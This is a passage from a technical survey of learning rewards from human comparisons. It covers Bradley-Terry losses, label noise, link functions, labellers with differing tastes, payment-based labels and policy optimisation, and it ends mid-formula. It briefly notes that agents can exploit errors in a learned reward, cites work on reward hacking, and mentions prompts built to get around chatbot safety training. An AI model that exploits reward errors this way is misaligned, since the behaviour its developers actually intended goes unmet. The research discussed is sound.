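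The evidence is mixed on whether to keep a ranking whole or split it. Katkuri and colleagues cite theoretical work in which keeping the ranking whole uses the data more efficiently, but also a study in which splitting it was faster to compute and performed better. They tried rankings of three, four and five images in their own robot-arm experiments. On each task, the Plackett-Luce version was competitive with or better than the other methods for at least one of these sizes. Having three sizes to choose from gives the Plackett-Luce version an advantage over a method with only one.

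### Ties and mistakes

The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie. Christiano and colleagues recorded "equally good" as $\mu = 0.5$, which splits the label evenly between the two segments, and dropped pairs that the labeller couldn't compare. For the segments with returns of 1.2 and 0.4, a tie gives a loss of 0.77. The gradient with respect to the gap in returns is 0.19, so training narrows the gap. The loss is lowest when the two returns are equal. Ties were common in some Atari games, where both segments often had a true reward of zero, but Christiano and colleagues found ties informative as long as there weren't too many.

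Mistakes are a bigger problem. The model allows for many errors when two scores are close but almost none when they are far apart, as in the spill example, where the probability of preferring the spill is one in 66 million. Real labellers sometimes misread the question or click the wrong button, however obvious the answer is. One wrong label on an obvious pair can produce a very large loss, and fitting the model to reduce that loss may distort many other scores.

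Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the labeller answers at random 10% of the time. If $\alpha$ is the share of random answers, the predicted probability becomes

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{\alpha}{2} + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma(\Delta).$$

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses the same formula for the choices of language models. With $\alpha = 0.1$, every answer has a probability of at least 5%. If the predicted gap is 10 in favour of one segment and the labeller picks the other, the loss is 3 instead of 10. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap falls from almost 1 to less than 0.001, so the label has almost no effect.

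### Ensembles and held-out comparisons

A large network can memorise a few hundred comparisons without learning anything useful about other segments. To limit this, Christiano and colleagues held back $1/e$ (about 37%) of the comparisons from each network. They penalised large parameters and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on the held-back comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training comparisons.

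They also trained an ensemble of networks, usually three, each on its own random sample of the comparisons. They normalised each network's scores before averaging them, because the networks can learn different scales and offsets. Disagreement between the networks also helped them choose which clips to show the labeller next.

The most common test of a finished reward model is held-out accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which it gives the preferred item a higher score. Labellers' inconsistency limits how high this can be. Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so a model can pick the preferred items and still be far too confident. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends also checking calibration and the behaviour that results from using the reward. In a well-calibrated model, labellers agree with about 70% of the predictions that have a probability of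 0.7.

### Constants that the loss cannot detect

Adding the same number to both returns doesn't change $\Delta$, so the predicted probability, the loss and the gradient stay the same too. If each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, the reward model could even add a different constant for each prompt without affecting the loss, and more comparisons of this kind can't determine those constants.

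Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which answer has the highest reward. It also doesn't change which policy is best when a language model trains on the reward, because each prompt's constant adds the same amount to the average reward whatever the model answers.

The constant matters when a reward applies to each step and episodes can have different lengths. In the cup example, subtracting 3 from every step changed the best route. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives a more extreme case, where an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step turns the loss into a gain of 1, so the best policy becomes avoiding the goal forever.

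Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards to average zero, since the comparisons didn't determine the offset. In a task where the agent can finish early, the choice of offset could decide whether finishing is worthwhile. They avoided this problem by making episodes fixed in length or continuous and replacing early endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn, though their stated reason was that the moment an episode ends can reveal information about the task.

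The earlier remedy of continuing a finished task with a reward of 0 per step works only if some of the compared segments include an ending, so that labellers can compare stopping with carrying on. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* tested this on 100 randomly generated grid worlds with simulated labellers, and on one grid world with human labels. Without segments that ended early, the standard method did worse in the simulations and much worse with the human labels. The remedy also assumes that people value the time after the end at 0, which may be wrong if finishing frees the robot for another useful job.

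For language models, the constants matter when developers compare scores across prompts, for example to keep only the best answers in a large training set. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studied this with 378 prompts, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models each scored all the answers, and the top 30% by each model's scores had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

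The researchers then estimated each prompt's average score from separate answers and subtracted it. This did not change the ranking of answers to any one prompt, but the average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points, with the largest drop for a model trained only on pairwise preferences. So although the loss leaves each prompt's constant undetermined, the constants the networks learned contained useful information. This may be because a single network scores the answers to all the prompts, so what it learns about good answers to one prompt affects its scores for others.

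This information can be lost without lowering accuracy on the usual test. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with and without a term that matched each prompt's average score to its average human rating. For the larger of two model sizes, the version without the term was slightly more accurate within prompts (76.1% versus 75.3%), but the answers it selected were rated 0.12 points lower on average. The term requires ratings, but comparing answers to different prompts could also link their scores. Sun and Shen argue that comparing only answers to the same prompt has no inherent advantage.

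### A loss that ignores hopeless pairs

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, propose an alternative to the cross-entropy loss. It comes from a measure of how well a reward function agrees with a labeller. If the reward ranks $P$ pairs in the same order as the labeller and $Q$ pairs in the opposite order, and there are no ties, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

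$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P-Q}{P+Q}.$$

A reward that gets 80% of the pairs right scores 0.6. Perfect agreement gives 1 and complete disagreement −1.

The researchers first tested whether the coefficient helps people write rewards by hand. Eleven practitioners adjusted eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which a craft must land on a pad. All could see the returns their weights gave to example trajectories, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the final rewards from those six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The six also reported about 30% less mental workload.

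The difference in landings was statistically significant but came from very few people. In the group without the coefficient, four of the five rewards never led to a landing on the pad and the fifth almost always did. A higher coefficient didn't guarantee a better reward. One participant's weights scored 0.62 and led to a landing on the pad every time, while another's scored 0.73 and did so only 17% of the time.

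Counting pairs doesn't provide a gradient, so Muslimani and colleagues use a smooth approximation to train reward models. With $y = 1$ if the labeller preferred the first trajectory and $y = -1$ otherwise, the *Soft-TAC* loss for a pair is

$$L = 1 - y\tanh(\alpha\Delta),$$

where $\alpha$ here controls how sharply the loss responds to the gap. This loss can't exceed 2, however wrong the prediction is. The table shows how strongly one label pushes on the gap when it contradicts the model, with $\alpha = 1$ for Soft-TAC.

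| Gap in favour of the segment that the labeller rejected | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with 10% random answers | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

Soft-TAC soon stops fitting a label that is mistaken or that the reward model lacks the features to explain. It also ignores a correct label if the model is confidently wrong about that comparison.

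Muslimani and colleagues compared Soft-TAC with plain cross-entropy on three standard simulated tasks and in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The last column shows results for agents trained on each task's existing reward.

| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Existing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher, return (higher is better) | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
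| Hopper, return (higher is better) | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time | 270.7 s | 277.7 s | 276.0 s |
| Gran Turismo 7, incomplete laps | 1.2 | 11.0 | 5.0 |

Soft-TAC had a better average than cross-entropy in every row, but the difference was statistically significant only in Gran Turismo 7. In that experiment, a program labelled 1,429 pairs by lap time, and the reward model learned only the weight for progress along the track, while the rest of the reward stayed fixed. Soft-TAC set this weight to 7.0 and cross-entropy set it to 0.5. With cross-entropy, the gradient from pairs the model got wrong cancelled the gradient from pairs it got right, so the weight stopped growing.

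In another test with 118 comparisons of driving style, agents trained with Soft-TAC to drive aggressively left the track more often than those trained with cross-entropy. For timid driving, the differences between the two losses were not significant.

Unlike the loss Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, the cross-entropy baseline did not allow for random answers. Such an allowance also reduces the influence of badly mispredicted pairs, as the first table shows, so Soft-TAC's advantage might be smaller against a baseline that included one.

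Muslimani and colleagues also prove that wrong labels don't change which reward is best under Soft-TAC, as long as each pair's label is wrong less than half the time and some reward fits all the correct labels. But the proof applies only as $\alpha$ approaches infinity, and the experiments used $\alpha = 1$. In that limit, the loss depends only on the order of the returns, so both reward functions in the earlier example with three final states would have a loss of zero, although they lead to opposite policies.

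Even with $\alpha = 1$, Soft-TAC loses some information about the size of the gaps. If labellers prefer one segment to another 70% of the time, cross-entropy is lowest at a gap of 0.85, where the predicted probability is also 70%. For the same pair, Soft-TAC keeps widening the gap, as it would if the labellers all agreed.

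## Where do the magnitudes in a learned reward come from?

A comparison records which trajectory won but not by how much. The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of the gap from how consistently labellers choose the winner. If they pick one trajectory over another with probability $p$, the gap in return is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An even split gives a gap of 0, a 70% majority gives 0.85 and a 90% majority gives 2.2. Wang and colleagues propose an algorithm that infers the gap directly from these splits. When a trajectory's reward is uncertain, the algorithm has labellers compare that trajectory many times with one fixed alternative, averages their answers, and finds the gap that would produce that average.

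These reward gaps are measured in units of the labellers' noise. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates careless labellers by dividing each gap by a temperature $T$ before applying the logistic curve. If they label a pair correctly 90% of the time when $T = 1$, they do so only 75% of the time when $T = 2$. A reward model fitted to the noisier answers would learn a gap of 1.1 instead of 2.2 for the same two trajectories.

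If all pairs are equally noisy, doubling the noise halves every reward gap. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged and only weakens the reward relative to any penalty for drifting from a reference policy. But the best policy can change if some pairs are noisier than others, or if the noise follows a different curve from the one the model assumes.

### One set of choices, two best actions

Wang and colleagues show how much can depend on the assumed curve. As in their earlier example, an agent ends in one of three final states, but this time the labellers make mistakes, preferring $s_1$ to $s_2$ 70% of the time, $s_2$ to $s_3$ 80% and $s_1$ to $s_3$ 90.3%.

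A logistic link function fits these rates exactly, and so does a link made of two straight lines. In the second link, the probability of preferring the better state is $0.5 + \Delta$ for gaps $\Delta$ up to 0.3 and rises about half as fast beyond that. Action $a$ leads to $s_1$ with probability 0.61 and to $s_3$ with probability 0.39, and action $b$ always leads to $s_2$.

| | Logistic link | Straight-line link |
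|---|---|---|
| Reward for $s_1$ | 0.847 | 0.2 |
| Reward for $s_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for $s_3$ | −1.386 | −0.3 |
| Value of $a$ | −0.024 | 0.005 |
| Value of $b$ | 0 | 0 |
| Better action | $b$ | $a$ |

Even with the exact value of every choice rate and transition probability, the agent can't determine which action is better without the link. The published proof reverses the two probabilities and swaps the two best actions, but its conclusion holds once these slips are corrected.

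On a scale from 0 for $s_3$ to 1 for $s_1$, $s_2$ is at 0.62 under the logistic link and 0.60 under the straight-line link, so the choice of link changes the recommended action only if $a$ leads to $s_1$ with a probability between those two numbers. Links can differ more when labellers nearly always agree. The next table compares the logistic link with the normal link from Thurstone's model, with each reward gap given as a multiple of the gap for a 55% majority.

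| Share of choices for the winner | Logistic link | Normal link |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 10.9 | 10.2 |
| 99% | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| 99.99% | 45.9 | 29.6 |

The top rows are a good argument for the Bradley-Terry model. Any smooth link is nearly straight around an even split, so for close pairs the choice of link hardly affects the relative sizes of the reward differences, and the mathematically simplest link is a reasonable choice. The argument is weaker for disasters, because labellers almost always agree about those. Suppose they prefer a quick delivery to a slow one 70% of the time and a slow delivery to a spill 99% of the time. The slow delivery's break-even probability is then 0.84 under the logistic link and 0.82 under the normal one. If going between the chairs succeeds 83% of the time, the robot should do it under the normal link but not under the logistic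 one.

Data can rule out some links. Given the 70% and 80% rates in the three-state example, the normal link predicts that $s_1$ beats $s_3$ 91.4% of the time, while the logistic link predicts 90.3%. Telling these predictions apart would take roughly 3,000 comparisons of that one pair, even if the other two rates were known. More outcomes would provide more checks, but few datasets contain so many repeated comparisons.

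*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, says that the link encodes the noise in comparisons and that different kinds of noise lead to different training objectives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests interpreting a learned reward only by the comparisons and rankings it implies. That is sensible for a person reading the scores, but an agent that averages over random outcomes also uses the sizes of the gaps between them.

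### Differences that are hard to see

Noise may also vary from pair to pair. A reply with a subtle factual error can look as good as a correct one, and labellers in a hurry will split almost evenly between them. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this with

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \eta + \beta\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap that a labeller would see after careful thought, $\beta$ is the attention they give to the pair, and $\eta$ is a tendency to favour one side regardless, such as the more familiar format. With $\eta = 0$, a 55% majority could come from a gap of 0.2 and full attention ($\beta = 1$) or from a gap of 4 and very little attention ($\beta = 0.05$). The Bradley-Terry model treats both as a gap of 0.2.

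Choice rates alone can't separate the three quantities. Xing proves that for any rewards, some set of tendencies $\eta$ reproduces the observed rates exactly. More labels of the same kind would only make the estimates of those rates more precise.

Uneven attention from labellers can reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, three replies A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and labellers pay close attention only when comparing B with C. At one noise level, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, so the majority prefers the better reply in every pair. But if the three pairs are equally common, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks replies by their overall share of wins, which is 64% for B and 60% for A. It gives B a reward of 1.11 and A a reward of 0.98, with C at 0.

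If one reward explained all the choices, the log odds would add up to zero around any loop, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. Xing looked for violations in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between replies from two chatbots. Among 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots, about 4.2% of the variation in log odds was cyclic, meaning that no single reward can represent it. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average and would reach the observed level less than 1% of the time.

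As Xing acknowledges, the loops don't prove that inattention was the cause, since pooling many voters and prompts can also create them. They are also small. After allowing for chance, using a single reward loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, so the Bradley-Terry model describes these votes very well. But that doesn't show what people would choose after checking the replies carefully.

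### When labellers never disagree

If labellers always prefer one trajectory to another, the logistic loss has no minimum. It is 0.0067 when the gap between the two trajectories' rewards is 5 and 0.00005 when the gap is 10, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. Statisticians call a whole dataset separable if some reward ranks every pair as the labellers did. The loss has no minimum on such a dataset either, because doubling that reward always lowers the loss.

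Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that an infinite reward gap would also overpower the usual penalty for drifting from the reference policy, so the trained language model would never give the losing reply, however strong the penalty. This can happen even when people disagree about which reply is better. If 80% of people prefer a reply, three randomly chosen labellers will all pick it about half the time, and the fit will treat their choice as certain.

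In practice, the gap stops growing, often because of a penalty on large rewards or an early end to training. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared rewards, which guarantees a single best fit. For one pair with unanimous labels, a penalty weight of 0.1 gives a gap of 2.1 and a weight of 0.01 gives a gap of 3.9. The labels are the same in both cases, so the size of the gap depends on the designer's choice of weight.

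The penalty also determines the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards. Suppose perfectly reliable labellers rank three outcomes and compare each pair equally often. By symmetry, the penalised fit puts the middle outcome exactly halfway between the best and the worst, however close the labellers think it is to either one. In the cup example, a slow delivery would get 0.5 instead of 0.9, and the robot would go between the chairs.

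Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that limited fitting of this kind helps explain why reward models work as well as they do, since it keeps the trained policy close to the reference. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes the drift towards probabilities of 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models and proposes a training objective that limits it. A method in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) instead assumes that the labels have no noise. But such labels contain only an order, so opposite policies can still fit them equally well.

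### One label per pair

Most preference datasets for language models contain a single label for each pair of replies. Whitfill and Slocum object that one choice doesn't show how often labellers would make the same choice again. This is true of a pair in isolation, but a reward model also learns from similar pairs. Suppose that labellers judge 1,000 pairs once each, that the main difference within each pair is that one reply includes a worked example, and that they choose that reply 700 times. The model can then learn that a worked example adds 0.85 to the reward.

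Sun, Shen and Ton give this idea a theoretical basis. They prove that a neural network's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided that the true preferences vary smoothly with the features of the replies and that training gets close to the best possible fit. The guaranteed error shrinks roughly as

$$n^{-s/(s+d)},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ is the number of features and $s$ measures how smooth and regular the true preferences are. With $s = 10$ and $d = 1{,}000$, a thousand times as much data reduces this term by only 7%. Actual networks may learn much faster than this worst case, but the theorem gives little assurance for language models, which use thousands of features.

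This way of learning magnitudes requires the network to treat different pairs as repeats of one another. Grouping pairs too coarsely mixes easy judgements with hard ones. If the network can distinguish every pair, each label is in effect unanimous, and the gaps between rewards grow without limit. The scale of a reward model for text therefore depends partly on the network's features and on when training stops.

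### Asking labellers what they would pay

Even exact choice rates measure how clear a difference is, not how much it matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare a reply with an obvious spelling mistake to one with dangerous medical advice. If each is paired with a corrected version, labellers will choose the corrected one nearly every time, so the Bradley-Terry model gives both corrections about the same value.

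Their impossibility proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts, with one model better on the first prompt and the other better on the second. Two developers agree about which reply is better in each case but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm will choose the same model for both developers, and it will be the wrong model for one of them.

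The proof assumes labels without errors, so it doesn't rule out Bradley-Terry inference, which gets its magnitudes from errors. Whitfill and Slocum argue against that inference with the spelling example, the lack of repeated labels, and data on how much people say they care. Part of the last argument is weak because it relies on their finding that stated values, pooled across pairs, don't follow a logistic distribution. The model requires that shape only for the errors on a given pair, and how the gaps in value vary across pairs depends on which pairs are in the dataset.

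To measure magnitudes directly, they asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one reply with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers reported that this took 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. If $w_i$ is the stated payment for replacing reply $y_i$ with $y_i'$ on prompt $x_i$, the reward $r$ is the one that minimises

$$\sum_i \big(r(x_i, y_i') - r(x_i, y_i) - w_i\big)^2.$$

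The difference in reward now has to match the payment itself, so no link function is needed. One pair with a high value, 6.34, contained a complete answer and a spreadsheet error message. A pair with a value of 0.13 contained two accurate answers, one slightly more formal and informative.

In the most direct test, two models differed on only three prompts, so a labeller could judge the models as a whole. The researchers trained one policy on the labeller's payments and another on the labeller's ordinary comparisons, then checked which model each policy favoured. In 90.3% of 401 cases, the payment-based method favoured a model the labeller liked at least as much as the other, compared with 83.3% for the comparison-based method.

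The two methods agreed in 353 of those cases, so magnitudes usually didn't change the choice. In the other 48, the payment-based method was right 44 times and the comparison-based method 16 times, counting both as right in the 12 cases where the labeller was indifferent. Without those 12, the counts were 32 and 4. This is good evidence that the stated amounts contain information about trade-offs, at least when the same person supplies the payments and judges the result.

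Whitfill and Slocum then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the full set of labels. Both versions learned from the labels without a separate reward model.

| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred reply | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, for differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, for differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
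| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory. Payments hardly changed how often the model favoured the preferred reply, but they shifted its successes towards pairs that people cared about and away from style. The paper's reported increase of almost 55% in Arena-Hard wins is less impressive than it sounds, because both models lost more than nine times in ten. It isn't clear how much a larger, more capable model would gain.

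The advantage was larger in a simulation that used another reward model as the labeller. Training on that model's exact reward gaps led to 50% more reward on average than training on its choices. But the simulated labeller made no mistakes, so the payment-based method received perfect magnitudes, while the comparison-based method had no error rates from which to infer them. Real labellers would probably narrow the difference, because they would give less accurate magnitudes and their mistakes would help the comparison-based method infer magnitudes.

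The labellers also never paid anything, and people often state higher amounts than they would actually pay. This is harmless if they exaggerate everything by the same factor, but not if they exaggerate more for some topics, such as safety. The method also assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same. These are serious assumptions, but they are at least about the strength of preferences, whereas Bradley-Terry inference assumes that mistakes reveal that strength, which the spelling example makes doubtful.

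Graded answers such as "slightly better" and "much better" are a less demanding compromise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticises earlier methods for adding hand-picked margins to the Bradley-Terry loss and instead uses ordinal regression, a standard method for ordered categories. A typical version assumes that the labeller perceives the gap in reward with some noise and answers "much better" if the perceived gap exceeds a threshold, which the model learns from the data. The paper reports consistent improvements across benchmarks. Each label contains more information than a simple choice, but the reward is still measured in units of the labeller's noise, so the method still needs a link function.

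### Labellers with different tastes

When developers pool many people's answers, an even split may reflect different tastes instead of a small gap in reward. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that even if each labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model, the group generally doesn't. They also prove that no amount of anonymous comparison data is enough to rank replies by their average reward across people.

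*The Sign Estimator* gives an example in which the fitted reward favours the option with the lower average value. Suppose 70% of people value a reply at 1 and the other 30% value it at −10, compared with an alternative worth 0 to everyone. The reply's average value is −2.3, so the alternative is better. But labellers choose the reply in about 51% of comparisons, so its fitted reward is slightly positive. If the minority valued the reply at −1,000 instead, almost nothing would change, because they already reject it nearly every time. The paper proves a more general version for rewards that are weighted sums of normally distributed features. In that setting, the standard fit gives less weight to people whose choices are more predictable, who tend to be the people who care most.

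Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if all pairs are equally common, the standard fit instead ranks replies by Borda count, the average probability of beating another reply. This is the share of wins that put B above A in Xing's example. In their own example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer not to see information about a grant for poorer students, so training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which greatly harms the few who need it. People who understand the ranking rule may also have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

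Borda counts depend on which alternatives are in the dataset. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of people.

| Reply | Reward for type A | Reward for type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If reply 3 makes up 2% of the replies in the dataset and the others are equally common, the standard fit ranks reply 2 first, but at 4% it ranks reply 1 first. The ranking changes even with unlimited data, and even though nobody's opinion of replies 1 and 2 has changed.

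Noise in the labellers' choices also affects which reply the learned reward favours. When all three replies are equally common, the fitted reward is highest for reply 1, but if the labellers' temperature is doubled, it is highest for reply 2, which has the higher average. Noisier labellers give a better result here because their choice rates stay closer to the straight part of the logistic curve, where a stronger preference still changes the choice rate noticeably.

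To gauge how common such reversals might be, the researchers estimated rewards for political groups from their answers to 1,519 survey questions. For 20% of the questions, changing how often each option appeared as an alternative could change the Borda ranking. The data came from opinion polls rather than judgements of chatbot replies, but they show that the problem can arise with real preferences.

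Knowing who gave each label helps. Suppose one person of each type judges every pair, and $\Delta_u$ is the gap for type $u$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that they all choose the first reply rather than all choosing the second are

$$\prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = \exp\Big(\sum_u \Delta_u\Big).$$

The unanimous cases therefore give the sum of the gaps, and hence the average. Shirali and colleagues tested this with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The reward model's agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. However, the method discards every pair on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any method in a broad class that trains the policy directly must also discard these pairs if it is to find the correct policy.

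*The Sign Estimator* proposes handling anonymous labels by replacing the logistic loss with one that only counts how often the reward ranks a pair correctly. If people's tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority always prefers the reply with the higher average reward, so the new loss recovers the right ranking. In simulations with language models imitating real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It would not help with the reply that 30% of people strongly dislike, because tastes there are lopsided and the majority favours the wrong option.

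Siththaranjan and colleagues instead estimate a range of possible rewards for each reply, which is wide when labellers judge by conflicting standards. They tested this on a dataset in which some labellers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Ranking replies cautiously, by the lower part of the range, made the reward model much less likely to favour harmful replies to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

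Another option is to fit a separate reward for each type of person and average the results, which Shirali and colleagues consider more practical when there is enough data. But each reward is measured relative to the noise in that group's choices. A careful labeller with mild preferences can make the same choices as a hasty one with strong preferences, so averaging their rewards assumes that both are equally noisy. Whitfill and Slocum face a similar problem with payments. They put labellers on a common scale by dividing each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, which assumes that all labellers' preferences vary equally in strength.

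## How is the decision problem solved with a learned reward?

The second stage is to solve the MDP with the fitted reward. If the MDP is small and its transition probabilities are known, it can be solved exactly. For robots, games and text, the agent has to learn by trial and error, and it may learn to exploit mistakes in the fitted reward.

### A small problem, solved exactly

Suppose that comparisons of the cup-carrying robot's attempts have produced a fitted reward of −0.5 for each step, 4 for a delivery and −2 for a spill. Value iteration starts with a value of 0 for every state and applies the Bellman equation to all of them repeatedly. At the kitchen door, the two options have these values:

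| Pass | Taking the gap | Going the long way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The long route has four steps, so the reward for its delivery takes four passes to affect the value at the door. Further passes don't change the values. The policy then selects the highest-valued action in each state, which at the door is to take the long route.

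The calculation is exact, but its answer depends on the fitted rewards. If the fitted reward for a spill were −0.5 instead of −2, the gap would have a value of 2.1 and the robot should take it. Comparisons hardly distinguish these two values, because under either one labellers would prefer a slow delivery to a spill at least 97% of the time.

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent has to learn them too. The algorithm in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) keeps one probability distribution over the possible transition probabilities and another over the possible step rewards. In each round, it draws two complete MDPs at random from these distributions and solves each by value iteration. The agent runs each resulting policy once, the labeller picks the better trajectory, and the algorithm updates both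 distributions. Early on, the two draws often lead to different policies, so the agent explores. As evidence accumulates, the draws become more alike. The method is meant for settings where a trial takes about as much effort as a comparison.

### The training loop for larger problems

Value iteration has to visit every state, which is impossible for a robot with cameras and a dozen joints. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks for the policy and the reward model and trains them in alternation:

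1. The agent acts with its current policy and stores each step.
2. The algorithm picks pairs of segments from the stored behaviour.
3. The labeller compares the segments in each pair.
4. The algorithm refits the reward model to all comparisons so far.
5. The new reward model rescores the stored steps.
6. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy using the new scores, and the loop starts again.

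Christiano and colleagues ran the acting, labelling and fitting at the same time. The policy therefore had to learn from a reward that kept changing, which is why they chose policy gradient methods. These methods adjust the policy directly, making actions that led to high rewards more likely. They also rescaled the learned reward to a constant standard deviation. Rescaling did not change which policy was best, because their training had no penalty tied to a reference policy.

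Their algorithms learned only from recent behaviour, so they did not need the fifth step. Off-policy algorithms reuse old experience, and its scores go out of date whenever the reward model changes. *PEBBLE* (2021) solved this by rescoring all the agent's past experience after each update to the reward model. Rescoring requires neither the labeller nor new attempts at the task, so the agent can learn more from each comparison.

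The loop also needs behavior to compare at the start, when the untrained agent does little of interest. In *PEBBLE*, the agent first seeks out varied states without any labels. Katkuri and colleagues used the same kind of warm-up in 2026 for their simulated robot arm, rewarding it for reaching states far from those it had visited. In each round after that, they collected one new attempt of at most 500 steps, obtained a few rankings from a vision-language model, refitted the reward and updated the policy. Their best configuration reached an average final success rate of 86%.

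### What Christiano and colleagues achieved in 2017

Christiano and colleagues were the first to show that this loop could train deep networks on hard tasks, using labels on less than 1% of the agents' behaviour.

| Task | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
| The same tasks, simulated labeller | 1,400 | Slightly better than training on the true reward |
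| Atari games BeamRider and Pong, simulated labeller | 3,300 | Matched or came close to training on the true reward |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg by a two-legged robot | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Stayed almost exactly level for much of the time |

An agent can do better with a learned reward than with the true one, possibly because the learned reward gives feedback before the agent succeeds. The learned reward tended to be positive for any behaviour that usually came before success. On a task with a four-legged robot, human labels worked better than simulated ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips where the robot was upright.

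The Atari results were more mixed. With simulated labels, the agent eventually came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Seaquest and Q*bert but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout, it improved substantially but never matched ordinary reinforcement learning. Human labels often gave results similar to those from 40% fewer simulated labels. This comparison is rough because each result with human labels came from a single training run, and the researchers supplied the labels for two of the robot tasks and all three new behaviours.

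"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimates that about 5,000 labels for one Atari game cost $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing cost $25, so reducing the number of labels further would have saved little money.

### Text generation as a decision problem

*From r to Q* (2024) defines text generation as an MDP in which the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and each action appends a token. The only randomness comes from the choice of prompt and the model's sampling.

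The reward model scores complete answers. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) therefore gives every token a reward of 0 except the last, which earns the score of the whole answer. The task then moves to a final state with no further reward. Rewards are not discounted, so the return is the answer's score $R(x,y)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer.

Value iteration is hopeless here. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. Developers instead sample answers from the model, score them, and follow the policy gradient

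$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y_{<t}$ is the answer before token $t$, and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average score for that prompt. Answers that score above the baseline become more likely and the others less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same weight in the update, whether or not it improved the answer. The standard algorithm for this, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how far the policy can move in one update.

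### The penalty for drifting from the reference policy

If the score were the only objective, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, write the standard objective as

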